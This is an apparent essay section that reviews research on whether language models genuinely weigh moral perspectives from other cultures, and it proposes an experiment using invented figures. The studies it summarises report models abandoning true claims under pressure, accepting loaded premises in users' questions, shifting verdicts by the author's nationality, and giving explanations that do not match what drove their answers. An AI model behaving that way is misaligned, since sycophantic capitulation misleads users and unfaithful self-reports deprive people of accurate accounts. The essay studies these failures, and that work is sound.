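Attributing a statement to a particular source can greatly change how much a model agrees with it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, changing only the stated author. Agreement fell in all four models when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when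 it came from "a person" and at 0 per cent when it came from "a person from China".

Who the author is can reasonably matter somewhat, because the colleague has seen his own wards and a local doctor hasn't. A fair test would therefore keep his name on his observations and change it only on his arguments.

The next check is whether the answer includes the colleague's reasons or only his vocabulary. A model can mention family harmony and shared burdens, then give the same advice it would have given without him, much like a persona that has only picked up a group's phrases. A reader can delete those phrases and see whether any step of the argument fails, or look for a reply to his point, like the one South Africa's Constitutional Court gives when it declines to follow a foreign ruling. These checks catch crude tokenism, but a model can still write a thoughtful paragraph about the colleague that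 had no effect on its verdict, or use his point without crediting him.

### Why not ask the model?

The model will readily produce an explanation of how it took the colleague's view into account. But the explanation comes from the same system, whose training rewarded answers that people liked, and it may be plausible without describing what produced the answer. In Germani and Spitale's example, DeepSeek Reasoner's reasoning for the score of 0 per cent included the statement that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle. Its explanation for the score of 85 per cent was about the quality of the argument. A reader needs both explanations to see how much the author's nationality mattered.

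Researchers therefore test explanations against behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model name an edit that would change its answer, then checks whether the edit does change it. A reader could ask the model what would have made it side with the colleague, then supply that in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong.

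A reader learns less from a changed answer than she might think. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites its own explanation to support a different answer, then answers again given the rewritten version. If its answer switches, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that goes along with any text it receives would easily pass, so this check needs to be used alongside the weak-reason test.

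### When the verdict stays the same

A perspective may affect a conclusion without changing the verdict. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured such shifts in eight models. For each of 78 moral dilemmas, they estimated how likely a model was to give each answer on a seven-point scale, before and after it read an argument for a different position. Arguments for a position one or two points away closed about 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, while those for a position four or more points away closed 7 to 24 per cent. The models seldom adopted these distant positions, but they became less confident in their original answers.

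Wang and Koch found that the effect of distance largely remained after they allowed for how persuasive each argument was, as rated by another model. The model may therefore give a perspective less consideration just because it is distant. Looking only at the verdict would miss the loss of confidence, but that loss doesn't prove that the model weighed the perspective. The model may become less confident whenever anyone disagrees with it, which the weak-reason test would reveal.

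Exceptions and stated drawbacks are easier to interpret, because a reader can compare them with what the colleague said. If the committee keeps "patient first" but lets a patient name a relative to hear the news with him, it has responded to the point about nursing at night. If it promises the colleague a seat on next year's committee, it hasn't addressed his point, and Arnstein would call the offer placation.

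Sometimes even the exceptions stay the same, and only the reasons for the rule change. Before the colleague came, the committee might have defended "patient first" on the ground that people own the facts about their bodies. Afterwards it might say that a patient who hears the news alone can ask for privacy, a chance he would lose with his family in the room. The two reasons differ when a man has already told his nurse, in private, that he wants his wife to hear first and decide how much he is told. Under the new reason, the doctor can go to the wife, because the man has had his chance to ask for privacy. The old reason leaves it unclear whether he can hand over that decision before he knows the facts.

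New reasons also give the colleague something to answer. He can point out that patients in his hospital ask for privacy by letter, and if that is true, the committee has to reconsider. This exchange could not have happened while the committee defended the rule with a reason he had never challenged.

The committee may learn only how to defend its existing practices. An Athenian who met a foreigner from a city without infanticide might have stopped calling the practice necessary and begun to call it merciful, and the infants would have been no better off. A reader can test whether a new reason affects the committee's decisions by finding a case in which it would require the committee to act differently and seeing what the committee does when that case arises.

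## Experiments that give language models perspectives from other cultures

Researchers have tried several ways to give a language model perspectives from another culture. They have asked it questions in that culture's language, set up debates in which one copy of the model argues for that culture's view, told the model to answer as someone from that culture, and supplied ethical theories and trained the model to apply them. Most of these researchers wanted models to serve users in more countries, so they seldom measured whether hearing from a culture changed a model's own conclusion.

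### Putting the question in another language

A model asked a question in Hindi might draw on what Hindi speakers have written, and so bring in their views without further effort. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They gave the models dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and the models had to reason step by step before judging the action in each one. Two sets of dilemmas came from English sources and one from a Chinese source, and the researchers translated each set into the other five languages. For the fourth set, UniMoral, native speakers of all six languages had supplied the judgments.

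Models agreed with English speakers when answering in English much more than they agreed with Hindi speakers when answering in Hindi. This suggests that answering in a language does not by itself give a model the moral views of its speakers. The researchers measured agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses cases that deserve one. On UniMoral, the best scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese dilemmas, models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish.

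The low Hindi score may mean that the models express views in Hindi that Hindi speakers reject, or that they reason badly in Hindi, where their explanations were also shorter. Farid and colleagues checked that their translations kept the original meaning, and UniMoral needs no translation, but the models could still be reasoning badly in Hindi. Either way, the hospital could not count on getting the colleague's view by typing the question in his language.

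The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues took the explanations of their best-scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B, and had another model score each one against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, had the largest share in five languages, between 0.38 and 0.56. The exception was Hindi, where deontology, an ethics of duties and rules, had the largest share at 0.38. An expert independently scored 40 of the explanations and came close to the scoring model's results. But the scoring model could not report a framework outside the ten, so the list itself may have produced some of the similarity.

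The verdicts changed but the principles mostly did not, which is odd for reflective equilibrium, where we would expect them to change together. This suggests that the language changed how the model interpreted the case, or how well it reasoned, more than it changed what the model considered important.

Farid and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the values native annotators reported in a questionnaire. Concern for care, which psychologists often treat as a near-universal moral value, did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. None of the measured values significantly predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

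Finally, Farid and colleagues traced the answers of one model, OLMo 2, to its training text, which its developers have published. When the model answered in Chinese, about 89 per cent of the matching web pages whose addresses were known were in Chinese. Yet only about 3 per cent of the words in its answers were copied directly from any source, and the share was just as low in other languages. So the model had been trained on material from the other cultures, but this did not make its reasoning correspondingly local. The tracing finds shared phrases, and the researchers warn that a shared phrase does not prove that a page caused a judgment.

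### Debates between agents

In these experiments, an agent is a copy of a model with its own instructions. Debate between agents seems a better way to hear a perspective, because the other side can object. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) paired seven small open-weight models in all 21 combinations. Some had been trained mainly on English text, and others on Korean, Chinese or a wider mixture. The models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and decided whether the characters' behaviour fitted local etiquette, violated it or did neither. The correct labels came from a reference work on cultures.

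Each pair followed the same steps:

1. Both models answer separately.
2. Each comments on the other's answer.
3. Both answer again, with the two comments in view.
4. If the second answers agree, that is the result, whether or not it is correct. If they differ, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and decides.

The result was more accurate than the single models' answers in 20 of the 21 pairings, and Ki and colleagues report that under-represented cultures gained in particular. But Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2 per cent on its own, and only two pairs reached that level with its help.

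Every prompt in the debates stated the local norm that applied to the story. The seven small models averaged 48.6 per cent accuracy without the norm and 66.9 per cent with it, before any debate. Debate then improved an individual model's accuracy by about 7 per cent on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the models the norm, and debate helped them apply it. The two models in a debate had different training, so one could notice what the other had missed, but neither spoke for a culture.

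In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), Tan, Jiang and colleagues gave five agents Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian identities, each with a short biography. The Western agent was a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam who values privacy and individual choice. The African agent was a 30-year-old health worker in Nairobi who values community and respect for elders. Each agent first answered an everyday question about food, festivals, manners, habits or customs. It then read the other four answers and revised its own, following an instruction to seek common ground while reserving differences. Another model then merged the five answers into one.

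Tan and colleagues measured how often judges found that the merged answers leaned towards no one culture. With GPT-4o and English questions, eight models acting as judges found no leaning in an average of 57.6 per cent of merged answers, against 47.6 per cent of GPT-4o's direct answers. For a panel of judges with cultural personas, the figures were 86 and 69 per cent. The method also helped more than switching language did. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the direct answers leaned towards East Asia 38 to 48 per cent of the time and still leaned towards the West 8 to 14 per cent of the time, while the debate cut the East Asian share to about 20 per cent.

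These scores depend heavily on the judge. Of the same direct answers, one judge rated 99 per cent as free of bias and another rated 10 per cent. The researchers counted tied votes on the panel as no bias, which favours neutral verdicts, and ran each test once because of the cost.

Whether differences survive the debate depends on the kind of question. Direct answers to one question in the study named hotpot or roast chicken, while the merged answer also included mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. A list of dishes can include everyone's contribution, but a rule about who hears a diagnosis first can't. The instructions also make differences harder to preserve, because they tell each agent to turn culture-specific details into general principles and to finish by summarising what it shares with the others. The doctor and her colleague could agree that honesty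 and family both matter, and a summary saying so would score as neutral but give the hospital no rule.

The agents also agree partly because they are instructed to. When Tan and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of neutral answers fell from 80 to 61 per cent. Adding a third round lowered the share from 80 to 64 per cent, which they attribute to over-smoothing, a loss of valuable cultural detail. That explanation fits the measure poorly, because an answer that had lost its cultural detail should look more neutral. Each setting was run only once, so the drop could also be partly noise.

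### Personas that try to persuade each other

The agents in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) argue about blame, which is closer to the two doctors' disagreement than food and festivals are. The study used 131 relationship dilemmas posted on Reddit, selected because human raters had split evenly between blaming the author of the post and blaming the others involved. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B judged the same cases on a scale from 1 (the author is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are).

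The researchers drew 500 personas at random from about 10,000 combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The countries were Brazil, China, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. When two personas disagreed about a case, they debated it for up to five rounds, gave a new rating after each turn, and stopped as soon as their ratings matched.

Country had some effect on the first verdicts, with Chinese personas blaming the author most and French personas least. But ideology and personality had stronger and more consistent effects, and in some models country had no significant effect on which moral values a persona put first. Naming a persona's nationality may therefore not be enough to bring in the moral views of another culture. The colleague might also object to being treated as just an example of where he comes from.

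The debates had a similar problem. Personas with high openness and agreeableness reached consensus more often, and Liu and colleagues found that such personas also tended to be easier to persuade. Debates were more likely to end at a persona's starting answer if that persona was low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion. So whether the colleague conceded would probably depend on whether the developer had described him as warm and open-minded or as stubborn, even if the case for telling the family first was the same. Agents also became more confident in their ratings by the end of the debate, whether or not they had changed their answer.

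In a further test, GPT-4o's ratings changed with its assigned role, even though it received no new arguments or information about the cases. Its average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when it had to imagine being the author and 1.82 when it had to imagine being the author's opponent. The researchers compared these patterns in general terms with findings from psychology, but no real Nigerians or Brazilians rated the dilemmas, and every prompt was in English.

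### Ethical theories in the prompt and in training

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), including the moral philosopher Peter Railton, tested a way of getting models to use moral theories in six languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The model first reads a list of 37 "grounds" with descriptions and picks those that suit the case. The list includes theories such as deontology and contractarianism, which treats morality as terms that people could agree on, along with methods for handling conflict and uncertainty. The model then uses the grounds it picked to reason in the user's language.

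To test it, Lee and colleagues adapted 345 English dilemmas to each language's setting instead of translating them word for word. An American technology company might become a Korean one, for example. Native speakers checked the results. Each dilemma comes with a character whose values determine whether the correct answer is yes, no or ambiguous. In one, an Oregon fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and thought he could take some himself. The question is whether the character would accept punishing him. The correct answer is ambiguous, because the character cares about both ethics in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. The untrained model picked ten grounds but mentioned only two, both on the side of duty, and answered that punishment was acceptable.

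Giving models the theories did not reliably help. Averaged over three tests, the method raised the score of Qwen3-4B by 0.81 points out of 100, but lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 0.46 and Gemma3-4B by 3.46. The researchers then generated new dilemmas with known answers, let a model choose grounds and then reason, and trained it only on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. The trained models beat the originals by 4.23, 3.02 and 0.63 points.

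The separate contributions of theory and training can be worked out for Qwen3-4B on the adapted dilemmas:

| | Without the theories in the prompt | With the theories in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.81 | 58.75 |
| After training | 61.37 | 62.80 |

The theories had no effect without training. Training alone added about 2.6 points, and the theories added another 1.4 once the model had learned to use them.

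Lee and colleagues also measured which grounds helped most in each language. In English, these were reasoning under uncertainty and first principles, which they link to Enlightenment rationalism. In Korean and Chinese, it was contractarianism, which they link to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. These cultural explanations seem to go beyond the data. When they trained a model on one language and tested it on another, the gains tracked similarities in grammar and script. Korean and Hindi, which share a word order, each improved the other by 2.1 points, while Korean and Chinese, which share a Confucian heritage, barely helped each other. Contractarianism is also a theory from Western philosophy. A model that scores better with it in Korean has not been given a Confucian argument for telling the family first, and testing how it responds to one would require presenting that argument in Confucian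 terms.

Lee and colleagues' most useful finding is that, after training, some answers mentioned more of the model's chosen grounds but never weighed them against each other. Annotators checked 20 answers in each of three languages. Training raised the share of chosen grounds that the reasoning used from 52 to 61 per cent in English and from 32 to 37 per cent in Chinese. They call the weighing step reconciliation and leave it to future work, but it is the step that matters most to the colleague.

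### Matching a culture and changing one's mind

A model that can predict what the colleague would decide has learned something about him, but it has not necessarily reconsidered its own view. The two are easy to confuse because both produce answers that sound like his, but you can tell from each study's question and scoring method whose view the score describes.

| Study | What the model has to answer | Whose view the score describes |
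| --- | --- | --- |
| Farid and colleagues | How to judge the action in a dilemma | The model's own, compared with people's judgments |
| Ki and colleagues | Whether behaviour fits a country's etiquette | The country's, according to a reference work |
| Tan and colleagues | An everyday question about customs | Nobody's, since judges look for the absence of a leaning |
| Liu and colleagues | Who is to blame, in the role of a persona | The persona's |
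| Lee and colleagues | Whether a character would accept an action | The character's |

The first study asks for the model's own verdict but gives it no outside view to consider. The fourth records verdicts before and after a discussion, but the verdicts are those of characters that the researchers invented. None of the five asks a model for its own moral verdict both before and after giving it a culture's reasons.

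Matching can even penalise good reflection. Suppose the model considers the colleague's view and proposes that the patient learns first and can then name a relative to meet the doctor the same day. A test that accepts only one tradition's standard answer would mark this wrong whichever of the two traditions it used, although it may be the most thoughtful answer available.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much a model's own decision can differ from what it knows people do. The study gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. In separate prompts, each model answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

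The typical model judged reporting to be right more than 90 per cent of the time, with little difference by who the culprit was. But it predicted that people would report far less often when they were closer to the culprit. One model, o3-mini, judged it right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that people would not, out of loyalty. On the third question, the models' answers matched their view of what is right. They could describe the pull of loyalty but gave it little weight when they decided.

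That may be a sound decision, because people often fail to do what they ought to. The study did not cover different cultures, and nobody offered the models an argument for loyalty. But the study shows why an accurate description of the colleague's practice is poor evidence that the model has considered adopting it. Farid and colleagues cite a similar result from Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu, who in 2025 found a mismatch between the ethics that models express and the norms that the same models infer for 75 countries, with worse results outside the West.

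### When a changed answer is only a soft one

Even if researchers did ask for the model's own view before and after, and found that it had changed, this would be a good sign only if the model normally keeps a view until someone gives it a reason to change. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how firmly models hold claims that nearly everyone accepts: that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4.

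Each conversation began with the false opposite, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure for 20 turns, without offering any evidence about the claim itself. They used four kinds of challenge:

- appeals to friendship or partnership with the user
- doubts about whether a model can know anything
- attempts to use the model's earlier concessions against it
- attacks on the way it was arguing

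A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment about the true one. Eight models available in October 2025 all gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer and often saw through the appeals to friendship, but they still gave way to philosophical doubts. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training and eventually withdrew the claim about the world.

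Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five. Their results therefore show that models can give way, but give little indication of how often this would happen with an ordinary user. They used only English, did not put people through the same conversations, and deliberately left out moral claims. Models might hold moral views more or less firmly, but the way they deferred to bare claims about expert opinion in Kim and Flanigan's tests gives little reason to expect more firmness.

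They report that the models held on to a claim while they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out, so that it was "argument all the way down". The winning arguments had nothing to do with the Earth or with arithmetic, so this falls short of the openness to reasons we would want from someone hearing the colleague. A doubt about whether a model can know anything counts equally against every claim, so it gives no reason to drop one in particular. No model that ran out of rebuttals admitted that it could not answer the argument and kept its view anyway. The doctor does this when a fluent visitor leaves her without a reply and she still thinks he is wrong. Sometimes she is being stubborn, but at other times she has noticed that he speaks fluently without giving her a good reason to change her mind.

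In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each conflict. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical frameworks, compared them in pairs and learned from its own preferences. Those preferences usually matched people's when people clearly preferred one argument, which lessens the concern that the training was circular.

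The researchers then tested it on material that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoids a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, on either side of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the assumptions built into the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
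| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model had become steadier and more direct, but its judgment was no better. A larger model re-scored the answers and confirmed that the trained model accepted users' assumptions more often, by 4.3 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, had a similar but much larger effect. It cut the first figure in the table to 2.1 per cent and raised acceptance of users' assumptions to 29 per cent.

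The evidence comes from one small model with one run per training setup, and the changes on the last two rows are modest. The researchers point out that all five frameworks were Western. Still, the result is directly relevant to the hospital. Suppose a daughter writes, "In my father's culture, people never want to know, so how do I keep this from him?" A model that has become decisive and accepts her premise will give her a confident plan. It will give the same plan however she orders the options, so it would pass a stability test, but it may never mention that many people in her father's culture do want to know.

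### What a decisive experiment would look like

To tell reflection from compliance, researchers need cases in which the model ought to change its view and cases in which it ought not to, and they need to know which are which. Nobody knows this for most moral disagreements. The Athenians' mistake suggests a way around this problem, because their moral view rested on a false factual claim.

Researchers could write cases about hospitals in invented societies, as Neuman proposes for his own tests. In half of the cases, the home view would rest on a false belief. For instance, the home doctors might give bad news to patients before their families because they think relatives never pass it on, but records show that relatives nearly always do. In the other half, the outsider's view would rest on a false belief. He might tell families first because he thinks patients who hear first lose the will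 to live, but the records show no such effect. The model would see the records in both halves. It would give its view, hear the outsider, and give its view again.

The figures below are invented. Each movement is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model sides with the outsider.

| | Movement when the home view rests on the error | Movement when the outside view rests on the error | Average movement | Difference |
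| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that weighs reasons | 40 | 5 | 22.5 | 35 |
| A model that complies | 40 | 38 | 39 | 2 |
| A model that ignores outsiders | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

An experiment that measured only average movement would rank the compliant model as the most open-minded. The difference between the two movements identifies the model that weighs reasons. Researchers should also reverse the roles, so that the model starts from the outsider's society and hears from the home doctors. Otherwise a model with a fixed preference for one style of argument might pass by luck.

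A researcher would need about 160 answers in each condition to distinguish a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 45 per cent at the usual significance level and power. Using many different cases matters more than collecting many answers to one case, since a model's 160 replies about one patient are weak evidence of how it would answer about another.

Records can settle the factual errors, but they can't show which side should change its view on whether an illness belongs to the family. On that question, the researchers could still vary the quality of the reasons, as in the tests of tokenism, and have people from both traditions grade those reasons beforehand. They could also check whether a change in the model's answers carries over to the right cases. Suppose the model's answers now support giving early warning to relatives who will nurse a patient at home. They should also support it for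 a woman with early dementia whose son will look after her, but not for a man whose only relative lives abroad and will do none of the nursing. A model that has only learned to repeat a phrase about families would probably treat the two cases alike.

Each model would answer three questions in separate conversations: what is right, what people in the outsider's tradition think is right, and what the hospital should do. The second question tests the model's knowledge of that tradition. Asking it separately would keep researchers from mistaking an accurate description of the tradition for a change in the model's own view.

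The experiment could also compare four ways of giving a model the same perspective: asking the question in another language, assigning a persona, providing real people's testimony with their reasons, and providing a written ethical theory. For the theory, scholars of a non-Western tradition could write, for example, a Confucian account of family duties and state what follows from it in a few cases. A Western theory of the same length would serve as a control, because any extra page of moral argument may make a model more careful. Comparing the persona with the testimony would show developers how much worse, if at all, the persona performs, which matters because testimony costs much more.

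After the model had settled on a view, the researchers would challenge it with pressure of the sort that Sokol and colleagues applied, such as an appeal to friendship, and with a relevant new fact. The model should keep its view under pressure but reconsider it in light of the new fact. The researchers would also describe the outsider's tradition once fairly and once with a loaded assumption built in, and see whether the model questions the assumption or builds on it. People from the tradition should judge at least some of the answers, because model judges' ratings of the same text ranged from 10 to 99 per cent.

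Doctors should go through the whole procedure too, because nobody knows how large a difference to expect from careful people, who also defer to confident visitors and dismiss foreign ones. If doctors scored 10 in the last column, a model that scored 8 would look much better than it does compared with an ideal reasoner, and the hospital would have reason to worry about its own committee's judgment.
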